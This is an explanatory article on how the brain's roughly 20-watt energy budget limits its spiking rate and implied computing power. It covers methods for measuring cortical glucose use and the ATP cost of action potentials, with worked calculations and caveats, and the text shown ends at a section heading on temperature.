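# The brain's energy budget as a limit on its computing power

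## What the estimate does and what it needs

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. It makes up about 2% of an adult's body weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to *The restless brain*, a 2015 review of the brain's spontaneous activity. Much of that energy goes to electrical signalling between nerve cells. Since the 1980s, several researchers have calculated how much energy a signal uses and compared it with the brain's fixed supply to estimate how many signals the brain can send and how much computing those signals allow.

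Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, divided the brain's power by the energy of one basic operation to get a maximum number of operations per second. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, itemised the energy used for signalling in rodents. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, rescaled their figures for the human cortex, the folded outer layer that uses about 44% of the brain's energy, to estimate how many of its neurons can be active at once. The later authors were interested in machines. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, argued that the brain's energy needs give no reason to doubt that artificial intelligence is feasible. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, considered the energy evidence alongside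 several other kinds in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

### What a neuron spends energy on

The brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, the cells that specialise in signalling, and about as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The axon splits into many endings, and each ending meets another cell at a synapse, a contact point with a very narrow gap. An average neuron makes between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses.

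The membrane around the cell keeps different concentrations of ions (charged atoms) on its two sides, with much more sodium outside than inside. At rest, the voltage inside is about 60 millivolts below the voltage outside, a difference called the resting potential. When something pushes the voltage inside up past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in, and the inside briefly becomes positive. This triggers the same change in the next stretch of membrane, so an impulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the axon.

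When a spike reaches a synapse, it can trigger the release of a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and opens channels in the receiving cell. This raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. The expected size of the change is the synaptic weight, which learning alters. Often the spike releases no transmitter. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, put the chance of this at between 0.5 and 0.9 for synapses in the cortex. A "synaptic event" here means the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not it releases transmitter.

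The inrush of sodium discharges the cell like a battery, and the cell then uses energy to recharge. Most of the recharging is done by the sodium pump, a membrane protein that moves three sodium ions out of the cell for each molecule of ATP it uses. ATP is the fuel molecule that cells make from food, and splitting one molecule releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules in a living cell (Laughlin and Sejnowski round this up to 10⁻¹⁹). *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, a 2019 review, points out that restoring ion gradients takes most of the energy neurons use for signalling. Ions also leak across the membrane all the time, so maintaining the resting potential takes energy even if the neuron never fires.

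The energy used by a spike can be defined narrowly or broadly. The narrow definition covers only the energy needed to carry the impulse along the axon, which for a bare axon is proportional to the area of membrane the impulse crosses. Lennie uses a broader definition, which gives a considerably higher figure because it also counts the flow of ions into all the receiving neurons and the release and recycling of transmitter.

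Some axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator with gaps about a millimetre apart. The spike jumps from gap to gap, so the cell has much less charge to restore per millimetre than in an unmyelinated axon, which has to recharge its whole surface. The brain's long-distance axons, many of them myelinated, make up the white matter. Grey matter holds the cell bodies, dendrites, synapses and local axons. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist interviewed in *How Much Energy Does the Brain Use?* (Richardson, 2019), says that white matter uses only 20–25% as much energy as grey matter, which is why the energy budgets concentrate on grey matter.

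### How fixed is the supply?

The whole estimate depends on the assumption that the brain cannot simply draw more power when it has more to do, and there is decent evidence for this. Unlike muscles, the brain has no fuel reserve and depends on a constant supply of blood. Hard thinking barely changes its total consumption. *The restless brain* reports that the extra energy associated with changes in brain activity is often less than 5% of the resting level. Lennie concludes that the brain must share out a limited resource, so strong activity in one region leaves less for the others.

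Local energy demand may vary more than the total does. Laughlin tells Richardson that a busy area needs at most about 8% more energy, but Lennie cites measurements in which glucose use in the visual cortex rose by about 50% between darkness and a rich flickering scene. Steady consumption is also evidence only of what the brain normally uses, and the brain may be able to use more for a few seconds. Any limit on spiking inferred from this evidence therefore applies to the brain's ordinary level of energy use, averaged over time and many neurons. Individual neurons can fire far above that average, and Lennie notes that some neurons in monkeys performing a task fire up to 100 times a second for short periods.

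### Why a spike is not a FLOP

People usually compare brains with computers in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation.

A neuron either fires or doesn't, and on the standard picture one spike is much like the next. A spike arrives at thousands of synapses, and its effect at each depends on that synapse's weight. In the simplest model, each arrival adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This addition takes a computer one FLOP, so a single spike corresponds to thousands of FLOPs. More detailed models of the synapse need more. But opposite cases are just as easy to find. In an example from Carlsmith, someone who multiplies two 32-bit numbers in their head uses a great many spikes to do what a computer does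 in one FLOP.

Brain activity has no natural conversion to FLOP/s, so researchers have tried other units. Merkle thought that neither megaflops nor "mips" (millions of instructions per second) suited the brain, and proposed counting synapse operations or the total distance nerve impulses travel in a second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication instead of arithmetic, in traversed edges per second. Sandberg complains of "apples-to-oranges" comparisons between such units, though he says this may not matter too much when estimates are made to the nearest order of magnitude. FLOP/s also leave out memory and the speed of data movement, and a machine short of either will leave its arithmetic units idle. Carlsmith's estimates assume enough of both.

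### The chain of the calculation

In full, the estimate has six steps:

1. Measure the power supply of the tissue, in joules (or ATP molecules) per second.
2. Work out what one spike costs.
3. Find the share of the supply that is left for spikes, after resting potentials and the general upkeep of cells have taken theirs.
4. Divide that remainder by the cost of a spike and by the number of neurons. The result is the sustainable firing rate, the average number of spikes per neuron per second that the supply can support.
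5. Multiply by the number of synapses to get synaptic events per second.
6. Multiply by the number of operations that one synaptic event is worth.

The third step is easy to forget, but omitting it inflates every later result. According to Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, only about half of the brain's energy use relates directly to information processing. They traced part of the rest to tasks such as rebuilding the cell's internal skeleton and making lipids.

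In symbols, let P be the power, a the share of it available for spikes, E the cost of one spike, N the number of neurons, S the number of synapses that each neuron's axon reaches, and k the number of FLOPs per synaptic event. Then

firing rate = aP / (N × E)

FLOP/s = firing rate × N × S × k = aP × S × k / E

The number of neurons cancels out, so the estimate depends on S/E, the number of synapses that spikes can reach per joule. If E includes the energy used at synapses, each extra synapse raises the energy per spike, so S and E rise together. The estimate will therefore be too high if E comes from a neuron with few synapses and S is a high count taken from elsewhere. Mixing figures from different brain regions can also cause errors, because a firing rate worked out for the cortex may not hold in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons.

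Physiologists can measure or calculate the first four steps, with errors, and anatomists can count synapses for the fifth, but modellers have to choose the value of k. Better measurements of the brain's energy use would therefore improve the estimate of the firing rate without helping to determine k.

Few authors work through every step from power to operations. Merkle goes straight from power to operations without estimating a firing rate. Lennie stops at the firing rate and what it implies for the number of active neurons. Carlsmith starts from the firing rate, giving most weight to energy-based estimates of it, and spends most of his effort on the later steps.

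### Three results that people confuse

Thomas Donaldson, an early reader of Merkle's estimate, wrote that a closer look might give reasons to doubt it by up to a factor of ten, but that this was trivial next to the question of what the estimate signified. Merkle (1989) quoted this in a Usenet reply, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*. Donaldson's question was a good one, because the brain's wattage can lead to at least three different results.

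One result is a limit on how many spikes the brain sends. As Laughlin and Sejnowski put it, "Energy supply limits signal traffic in the brain." This result depends on the first four steps of the chain and the assumption that the energy supply is fixed. It is a claim about physiology that recordings from neurons can support or undermine, and it assumes nothing about what a spike computes.

Another is an estimate of the computation sufficient to match the brain's abilities. It combines the firing rate with the assumption that some chosen number of FLOPs per synaptic event captures everything that matters for performing tasks. It also assumes that the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical messengers and the activity of non-neuronal cells, would not add much to the total. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has one existing bridge to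 study. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer. If the existing bridge is made of steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks are "equivalent" to it without saying what the equivalence is for. Similarly, an amount of computation sufficient to match the brain may be far more than a good program would need. Sandberg makes a related point about energy. The brain shows that a system can run on as little energy as it does, but other systems might do the same mental tasks with less. Even with a correct figure for the hardware, we would still not know how hard it would be to write or train the software.

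The brain's power budget can also be used to calculate a physical limit on any computer with the same power. This calculation replaces the measured energy used per spike with the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information must dissipate, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The result applies to any machine that runs on that power at that temperature, as long as its operations erase information. Turning it into a cap on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain requires assuming that the brain gets no more than about one FLOP's worth of useful work out of each bit it erases. Carlsmith finds that assumption plausible, and several of the experts he consulted were confident of it, but he does not consider the argument conclusive. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits on this scale as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current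 hardware.

Published work often fails to distinguish the three. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) explains the Landauer limit and then states without qualification that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on about 10 watts. Nobody has measured a rate of calculation in a brain. Any such figure depends on what its author counts as a calculation, and placing it next to a law of physics makes it look more certain than it is.

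*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) starts with an estimate of the brain's maximum computing rate, 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It assumes that each operation erases 128 bits at the Landauer limit, which gives a minimum of 2.37 watts. Since it allots about 3 watts of the brain's power to computing and communication, it concludes that the brain works within a factor of 1.26 of the physical minimum. But that factor depends on the 128 bits, which come from double-precision arithmetic on digital computers, where each number takes up 64 bits. Neurons do not use that format, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be adequate for modelling what happens at a synapse. With 8-bit numbers, the same formula gives a minimum of about 0.3 watts, roughly a tenth of the 3 watts allotted.

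## Measuring how much energy the cortex uses

Researchers can't directly measure the energy used by a living cortex, so they measure its fuel consumption. The rate at which the brain takes glucose and oxygen from the blood is a good guide to its energy use because it has almost no energy reserve. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, glucose supplies the vast majority of the brain's energy, though neural tissue can also turn some amino acids into ATP.

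### How researchers measure the brain's fuel

The oldest method compares blood from an artery with blood from the vein that drains the brain, then multiplies the difference in glucose or oxygen by the rate of blood flow. Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt worked out how to measure the flow in the 1940s, by having people breathe a low dose of nitrous oxide and tracking how fast the brain absorbed it. The method gives an absolute figure for the whole brain but not for the cortex alone, because the vein carries mixed blood from many regions. In BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, the entry *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain* gives 3.5 ml of oxygen per 100 grams per minute, or 49 ml a minute for a 1,400-gram brain. The whole resting body uses about 250 ml a minute, according to the 2022 review *Synapses*, so the brain's share is close to the commonly cited 20%.

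Positron emission tomography (PET) adds location. The subject receives an injection of FDG, a form of glucose with a radioactive fluorine atom attached. Cells take it up and carry out the first chemical step of breaking it down, but they cannot carry out the next one, so the FDG stays where it is and the scanner detects its decay. Bevington, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2026), in *Age-related changes to brain energetics revealed by PET/MRI imaging*, converted the scans to rates of glucose use with a standard formula:

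glucose use = K × C / L

Here K is the rate constant for the net uptake of FDG from the blood, C is the concentration of glucose in the blood plasma, and L is the "lumped constant", which corrects for slight differences in how tissue handles FDG and glucose. Bevington and colleagues set L at 0.65. Using 0.8 instead would lower the rates calculated from the same scan by 19%. Bevington's team scanned 24 healthy adults aged 35 to 80, but compared each region only with the same person's average, because noise and modelling assumptions limit the accuracy of the absolute values.

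PET also blurs the cortex, which is only about 2.5 mm thick. *The control costs of human brain dynamics* (2025) uses a map of oxygen consumption from 33 volunteers who inhaled radioactively labelled oxygen. The scanner could resolve details of roughly 4 to 5 mm, and the researchers then smoothed the data to 12 mm. At that scale, the signal from the cortex mixes with signals from the white matter below and the fluid above, which makes the cortex look less active than it is. Newer scanners produce sharper images. The one in *First-in-Human Imaging Results of PHAROS* (2026) clearly separated grey matter from white in a 30-minute scan of one volunteer.

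Even a sharper scanner couldn't show whether a cell burned its glucose completely, because FDG goes no further than the first step of glucose breakdown. A cell gets 30 or more molecules of ATP from a glucose molecule by burning it with oxygen, but only two from glycolysis, the stage that needs no oxygen.

Magnetic resonance spectroscopy (MRS) covers some of these later steps. It uses an MRI scanner to tell chemicals apart by the frequencies at which their atomic nuclei respond. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers follow glucose labelled with carbon-13 into the reactions that FDG never reaches. *In vivo X-Nuclear MRS Imaging Methods for Quantitative Assessment of Neuroenergetic Biomarkers* (2018) explains a phosphorus version that needs no label. The scanner suppresses the signal from one of ATP's phosphate groups, and the resulting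 drop in the signal from free phosphate shows how fast cells are turning phosphate into ATP. Researchers can therefore measure the rate of ATP production from outside the skull, although Quanta Magazine describes direct measurement of ATP in people as highly invasive. The signal is weak, so they have to average it over a large block of tissue.

The newest variant uses deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. In *Absolute Quantification of Brain Deuterium Metabolic Imaging* (2026), healthy volunteers drank deuterium-labelled glucose, and a 7-tesla scanner mapped the glucose and several of its products over time. The maps show a ring of lactate around the edge of the brain, which is probably a false signal from fat under the skin. The cortex lies just inside that edge, so the method is least reliable in the region that matters most for this estimate.

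Functional MRI, the most familiar kind of brain scan, uses the oxygen level of the blood to show changes in brain activity. It does not measure energy use or give an absolute rate of activity.

### Lennie's figure for the cortex

Lennie took a rate of 0.40 µmol of glucose per gram per minute from PET and MRS studies of people at rest. For the mass of the cortex he multiplied an average surface area of 190,000 mm² by a thickness of 2.5 mm, which gives 475 cm³, or 475 grams at one gram per cubic centimetre. The rest is multiplication:

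- 0.40 µmol/g/min × 475 g = 190 µmol of glucose per minute
- 190 µmol × 0.18 mg/µmol = 34 mg of glucose per minute
- 34 mg ÷ 77 mg for the whole brain = 44%
- 190 µmol × 30 ATP per glucose × 6.0 × 10¹⁷ molecules per µmol = 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP per minute

The 77 mg figure is Donald Clarke and Louis Sokoloff's textbook estimate for young adults. By these figures, the cortex makes up about a third of the brain's weight and uses somewhat less than half of its energy.

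We can convert the rate of either glucose use or ATP use to watts. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules, and splitting one molecule of ATP in a cell releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

| | Whole brain | Cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/min) | 77 | 34 |
| Power released by burning the glucose (W) | 20 | 9 |
| ATP made, at 30 per glucose (molecules/min) | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
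| Power delivered by the ATP (W) | 10 | 4.5 |

The cortex uses 9 watts of glucose, but the ATP made from it delivers only about half as much power, 4.5 watts, because cells lose the rest as heat while making the ATP. Biophysicists measure the energy a spike uses in ATP, so the number of spikes the cortex can power each second is 4.5 watts divided by the energy per spike. Using 9 watts instead would double the result.

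### Why published wattages differ

*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* distinguishes the brain's "oft-quoted" 20 watts of glucose from its watts of ATP. It assigns 3.5 watts of ATP to long-distance communication in the cortex and 0.1 to computation. Together, these are 18% of the brain's 20 watts of glucose but about 35% of its 10 watts of ATP. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* gives 10 watts for the brain, which matches the ATP figure, though this may be a coincidence.

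Jamadar and colleagues estimate that the brain uses about 17 watts. Oxygen measurements give the same figure, since the brain consumes 49 ml of oxygen a minute and each millilitre that goes into burning glucose releases about 21 joules. That much oxygen can fully burn only about 66 mg of glucose a minute, but the brain takes up 77 mg. Some of the gap may be measurement error, but some of it is real, because the brain uses a fraction of its glucose without oxygen even when oxygen is plentiful, as Blazey, Snyder and colleagues (2018) explain in *Quantitative positron emission tomography reveals regional differences in aerobic glycolysis*. An earlier PET study had found this fraction to be uniform across the grey matter. Blazey and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found clear differences between regions, so equal amounts of glucose need not mean equal amounts of ATP.

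If 11 of every 77 mg of glucose yielded only two ATP per molecule, the average yield would fall from 30 to about 26, and the cortex would have about 4 watts of ATP. But the yield from fully burned glucose may be higher than 30. Jamadar and colleagues give 30–32 ATP per glucose, and Bevington and colleagues give 32–34. If all the glucose were fully burned and yielded 34 ATP per molecule, the cortex would have 5.2 watts.

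Some estimates of the whole brain's power use are higher. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, estimates that the human brain needs 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. She assumes a somewhat higher rate of glucose use than Clarke and Sokoloff do, and counts four kilocalories per gram of glucose, the value used for carbohydrate on food labels.

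### Testing the 44%

The volume of the cortex looks like the weakest part of Lennie's calculation. Surface area alone ranges from about 160,000 to 250,000 mm² between people, which would put the cortex's share of the brain's glucose anywhere from 37% to 58% if nothing else changed (people with a larger cortex presumably have a brain that uses more energy overall). More worryingly, Lennie mentions in the supplement that Heinz Stephan, using different methods on a single brain, found about twice the volume. At 0.40 µmol of glucose per gram per minute, a cortex of 950 grams would use 68 mg a minute, or 89% of the brain's supply.

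This can't be right, because it would leave too little energy for the rest of the brain. With Lennie's volume, the other 925 grams of a 1,400-gram brain get 0.26 µmol per gram per minute. With Stephan's, the other 450 grams get 0.10. White matter uses about a third as much as grey matter, according to Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, or about 0.13 µmol per gram per minute. With Stephan's volume, the rest of the brain would therefore get less than white matter needs, even though it includes the cerebellum and other grey matter. His volume may be double Lennie's because anatomists sometimes count the white matter under the cortex as part of the "neocortex".

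Even a large error in the volume would have a limited effect on the estimated firing rate, since a cortex twice as large would have twice the energy and, at the same density, twice the neurons. An error in the rate of glucose use per gram would not cancel out in this way. Lennie describes 0.40 as mid-range and gives 0.60 as the highest value in the literature, which would raise the cortex's share to 67%. The studies tend to concentrate on sensory areas, which are among the most active, so they may overstate the average, while the blurring of PET images lowers the measured values.

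Lennie's estimate of the cortex's share also combines two kinds of measurement. He took the cortical rate from scans and the whole-brain total from a textbook figure based on blood sampling, so an error in the lumped constant would affect the cortical rate but not the total. Adding up glucose use across the cortex in one set of PET scans and dividing by the total from the same scans would reduce this problem, because the constant would largely cancel out. Bevington and colleagues had the scans and anatomical maps to do this, but they were studying ageing. *Bridging glucose metabolism and intrinsic functional organization of the human cortex* (2026) also addresses a different question, how energy use varies between cortical regions.

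Herculano-Houzel's estimate provides a check that uses her own measurements of cortical mass rather than Lennie's volume for the cortex. She multiplied 16 billion cortical neurons by the average glucose use per cortical neuron in several mammals and got 240 µmol a minute, which is 48% of the 498 µmol a minute that a similar calculation gives for the whole brain. This is close to Lennie's 44% partly by luck, since her average for cortical neurons has a standard deviation of about a third. Still, two rather different methods both give a little under half, and a share between 40% and 60% would fit most of the evidence.

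Measurements of mitochondria, the structures that make most of a cell's ATP, also suggest that grey matter uses more energy than white matter. ZME Science's *Scientists sawed a human brain into 703 cubes* (2025) describes a map in which grey matter had over 50% more mitochondria than white matter, and more efficient ones. But the map shows the capacity to produce energy in one dead brain, so it can't replace a measurement of energy use.

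### What mental effort adds

Jamadar and colleagues conclude that goal-directed thinking raises the brain's glucose use by only about 5%, or about one watt for a 20-watt brain. They take the figure from earlier work, so it may come from the same measurements as the similar figure in *The restless brain*. The total rises so little partly because the regions a task requires use more energy while the default mode network, a set of regions that is busiest when a person is doing nothing in particular, uses relatively less. Harder versions of a task use little more energy than the easy version.

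Lennie's sources found that activity raised the visual cortex's glucose use by about 50%, while Laughlin put the local increase in energy use at 8% at most. Herculano-Houzel cites an increase of 8–12% in the visual cortex's ATP production. These figures are compatible if the visual cortex fully burns little of the extra glucose. Suppose its glucose use rises from 100 units to 150. If it fully burns 7 of the extra 50 and gets two ATP from each of the other 43, its ATP production rises by only 10%. One of the two studies Lennie cites for the 50% was about glucose use without oxygen. Glucose use is therefore a reasonable measure of the energy budget at rest, but a poor measure of how much a burst of activity adds to it.

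Herculano-Houzel reports that energy use falls by about 45% when anaesthesia causes loss of consciousness, and she takes this as a sign that the conscious brain is working near the limit of its energy budget. The drop shows that an awake brain needs far more energy than an unconscious one, but it doesn't show that an awake brain couldn't use more than it does.

### Energy per neuron

Dividing Lennie's total by his figure of 19 billion cortical neurons gives about 3 billion molecules of ATP per second for each neuron, including the upkeep of the supporting cells around it. Much of what physiologists know about the energy used in signalling comes from rodents, so it would be useful to know whether this rate is specific to humans.

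Herculano-Houzel compared six species: mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. Their brains differ in mass by a factor of more than 3,600, but glucose use per neuron, averaged over the whole brain, differs by a factor of only 1.4. Per gram, human brain tissue has about a third as many neurons as mouse brain tissue and uses about a third as much glucose.

Karbowski had reached the opposite conclusion in 2007, that energy use per neuron rises with brain size. Herculano-Houzel used the metabolic rates he had collected, so they differed only on neuron density. He had assumed that it falls with brain size in the same way in all mammals, but her counts showed that it falls steeply in rodents and much less in primates. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, accepts that energy use per cortical neuron is roughly constant. He finds this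 remarkable because neurons in larger brains generally have longer axons and dendrites, and so should need more energy. To use the same amount, they must save energy somewhere, and he notes that they are less active on average. The sample is small, though, at six species including humans.

A constant energy allowance per neuron also means that rodent figures per gram don't apply to humans. BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage* quotes 33–50 µmol of ATP per gram per minute for mammalian neocortex, from Attwell and Laughlin. Lennie's figure for humans is 12 µmol. At the higher rates, 475 grams of human cortex would use 13 to 19 watts of ATP, more than the whole human brain makes.

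Energy use per neuron is similar across species but differs between parts of the brain. Herculano-Houzel calculates that the average neuron in the cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as the average neuron in the cerebellum. The human cerebellum has roughly 69 billion neurons, about 80% of the brain's total, but at her average rate they would use only about 60 µmol of glucose a minute, or 12% of what the whole brain uses. Dividing the brain's 20 watts evenly among its 86 billion neurons therefore gives only about a third of her figure for a cortical neuron and nearly six times her figure for a cerebellar one.

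## Calculating the cost of an action potential from axon surface area

The average cortical neuron gets about 3 billion molecules of ATP per second. A large part of the ATP that a single spike uses goes to the axon, and physiologists can calculate that part from the axon's length and thickness.

### From membrane area to ATP

A neuron's membrane is a thin insulating film between two salty fluids that conduct electricity. This makes it a capacitor, which stores charge in proportion to the voltage across it. A square centimetre of membrane has a capacitance of about 1 microfarad (µF), meaning that a change of one volt takes a millionth of a coulomb of charge. An axon is roughly a cylinder, so the charge needed to change its voltage is

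charge = C × π × d × L × ΔV

where C is the capacitance per unit area, d is the axon's diameter, L is its length and ΔV is the change in voltage.

Sodium ions bring this charge into the axon, at 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs each. More sodium enters than the voltage change requires, because potassium ions are leaving the axon at the same time. A sodium ion coming in and a potassium ion going out cancel each other electrically, but the cell still uses energy to put them back. The overlap factor, f, measures this waste as the sodium that enters during a spike divided by the minimum needed for the same voltage change. A factor of 1 means no waste, and a factor of 4 means that potassium cancels the charge of three-quarters of the sodium.

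The sodium pump then removes these ions, three per ATP, and brings potassium back in during the same cycle, so potassium needs no separate term. With e for the charge of one ion,

ATP per spike = C × π × d × L × ΔV × f / (3 × e)

In a typical 100-millivolt spike, at least 6,200 sodium ions must enter through each square micrometre of membrane, and the pump uses about 2,100 ATP molecules to remove them.

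The cost is proportional to surface area only if C, ΔV and f are the same throughout the axon and the spike reaches every branch. Estimates of the capacitance differ a little. *Complementary Tuning of Na+ and K+ Channel Gating* (Hu, Roth and colleagues, 2018) uses 0.9 µF/cm², and *Cable energy function of cortical axons* (Ju, Hines and Yu, 2016) uses 0.75 µF/cm². The height of the spike can differ twofold between types of neuron, and the overlap factor more than tenfold.

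### Lennie's human axon

Lennie starts from anatomical counts. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 4,000 metres of axon and 40,000 neurons, which gives each neuron 100 mm of axon within the grey matter. He leaves out the myelinated stretches that leave the cortex and come back. The average diameter is 0.3 µm. With a spike of 0.1 volts and an overlap factor of 4, the calculation runs as follows:

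- membrane area: π × (3 × 10⁻⁵ cm) × 10 cm = 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ cm²
- least charge: 10⁻⁶ F/cm² × 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ cm² × 0.1 V = 9.4 × 10⁻¹¹ coulombs
- charge including overlap: 4 × 9.4 × 10⁻¹¹ = 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ coulombs
- sodium ions: 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 2.4 × 10⁹
- ATP: 2.4 × 10⁹ ÷ 3 = 7.9 × 10⁸ molecules

Lennie reached the same result with a shorter calculation. He multiplied the ATP a rat neuron uses per spike by 2.5, because the human neuron's axon and dendrites are 2.5 times as long. He gives the charge as 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ coulombs and the total for a spike as 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP, and he attributes 33% of that total, or 7.9 × 10⁸ ATP, to the axon. The axon's share is equivalent to 6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules and is about a quarter of the ATP the neuron gets in a second.

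For a spherical cell body 15 µm across, the same formula gives about 6 million ATP per spike, which agrees with Lennie's figure of 0.25% of the total. The axon has more than 130 times as much membrane as the cell body. The agreement is worse for the dendrites. A full-sized spike in 10 mm of dendrite 0.9 µm thick would use 2.4 × 10⁸ ATP, but Lennie's figure is about 1.4 × 10⁸, which would correspond to a voltage change of only about 60 millivolts.

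The diameter is one of the less certain inputs because Lennie took it from rodents. He argued that a thicker cortex has longer axons but not thicker ones, partly because axon diameter correlates with cell body size, and human cell bodies are no larger than rodent ones. If human axons were 25% thicker and just as long, a spike would cost 25% more. But thicker axons might have to fit into the same volume of cortex. They would then have to be 36% shorter, because volume is proportional to the square of the diameter, and their surface area and the cost of a spike would fall by 20%.

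### Where the factor of four came from

In the early 1950s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the currents behind the action potential in the squid's giant axon. In 1975 Hodgkin used that work to show that about four times as much sodium enters during a spike as the minimum needed to produce it. In an interview for Akst's *Neurons don't waste energy*, the neuroscientist Michael Häusser compares the overlap of the sodium and potassium currents to "hitting the gas and the brake at the same time". Attwell and Laughlin applied the squid's factor of four to the rat brain, and Lennie applied it to the human brain.

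Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010), in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*, repeated the squid calculation by computer. At 18 °C, the temperature Hodgkin had used, the sodium entering each square centimetre carried 331 nanocoulombs. The minimum was 86, so the overlap factor was 3.85. At 6.3 °C the factor was 11.2. They also mention a modified version of the squid model with an efficiency of 40%, equivalent to a factor of 2.5. The squid's factor of 4 therefore applies to one model at one temperature.

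### Recordings from mammalian neurons

The first direct challenge came from Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009), in *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*. Mossy fibres are unmyelinated axons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The researchers recorded spikes in rat mossy fibres using patch clamp, in which a fine glass pipette is sealed onto the membrane. They then pulled off a patch of membrane, put it through the same voltage changes as a recorded spike, and measured the sodium and potassium currents. The sodium current had almost stopped before the potassium current got going, so the overlap factor was only 1.3. *Fast sodium channel gating supports localized and efficient axonal action potential initiation*, a study of mossy fibres in mice, also links their efficiency to sodium channels that shut quickly.

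Alle told Akst that other researchers would have to study other axons to make sure this one was not an exception. Häusser added that the study had inferred ATP use from the currents and that someone should measure it directly. *Axons*, a commentary in the journal eLife, describes how Andrea Trevisiol and colleagues (2017) have since done this in white matter, using optical sensors to track the ATP that axons consume as they fire.

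Also in 2009, Carter and Bean published measurements of sodium entry in the cell bodies of four types of mouse neuron. They found an overlap factor of 1.24 in the cortex's pyramidal cells, its main excitatory neurons, and 2 in Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used 1.24 for the whole cortex instead of 4. However, Carter and Bean measured channels in the cell body, while most of the membrane a spike travels along is in the axon, where the channels may behave differently.

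Hu and colleagues showed that the location matters by recording from the axons of fast-spiking interneurons in the hippocampus. These inhibitory cells have very brief spikes and more than 95% of their sodium channels in the axon. Models and recordings from cell bodies had suggested that their spikes were wasteful, but in 34 axon recordings at 34–37 °C, the median overlap factor was 1.6. The factor fell with age, from 2.3 in an axon from an 18-day-old animal to 1.3 in one from a 38-day-old, so recordings from very young animals may overstate the cost in adults.

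*State and location dependence of action potential metabolic cost* (Hallermann, De Kock and colleagues, 2012) reports the most relevant experiment for Lennie's calculation, because the recordings came from pyramidal cells in the rat's neocortex, the same type of neuron whose energy use he estimates. Efficiency varied widely within a single cell. The spike was inefficient where it started, in the first stretch of the axon, and as it travelled onward, but efficient where it spread back into the dendrites. Hu and colleagues put the factor for these axons at 1.8–2.3, and Ju and colleagues give a range of 1 to 2.4 for the different parts of the cell. Energy use per unit of membrane was among the highest at the start of the axon, but that stretch is short, so in Hallermann and colleagues' simulations the axon's many side branches and the dendrites used most of the energy.

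### How much efficiency varies between neurons

Sengupta and colleagues compared models of seven neurons from squid, crabs, bees, rats and mice. Each model represents the neuron as a single patch of membrane, so it covers how a spike is generated but not how it travels down an axon. The models use a membrane capacitance of 1 µF per square centimetre, so the minimum sodium charge per square centimetre, in nanocoulombs, equals the spike's height in millivolts.

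| Neuron | Spike height (mV) | Width at half height (ms) | Sodium entering (nC/cm²) | Overlap factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squid giant axon, 6.3 °C | 98 | 1.47 | 1,098 | 11.2 |
| Crab leg motor neuron | 106 | 0.93 | 364 | 3.4 |
| Mouse fast-spiking cortical interneuron | 129 | 0.47 | 315 | 2.4 |
| Honeybee Kenyon cell | 61 | 2.6 | 186 | 3.0 |
| Rat hippocampal interneuron | 55.5 | 0.65 | 76 | 1.4 |
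| Rat cerebellar granule cell | 69 | 0.2 | 72 | 1.04 |
| Mouse thalamocortical relay cell | 65 | 1.1 | 65 | 1.0 |

The shape of a spike is a poor predictor of how much energy it uses. The relay cell's spike is slightly taller than the honeybee cell's but uses about a third as much sodium. The granule cell and the relay cell use similar amounts of energy per spike, although one spike lasts more than five times as long as the other. Sengupta and colleagues cut the squid model's sodium use from 1,098 to 263 nanocoulombs by altering its channels, so even the squid's spike could in principle use much less energy.

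### The effect of temperature

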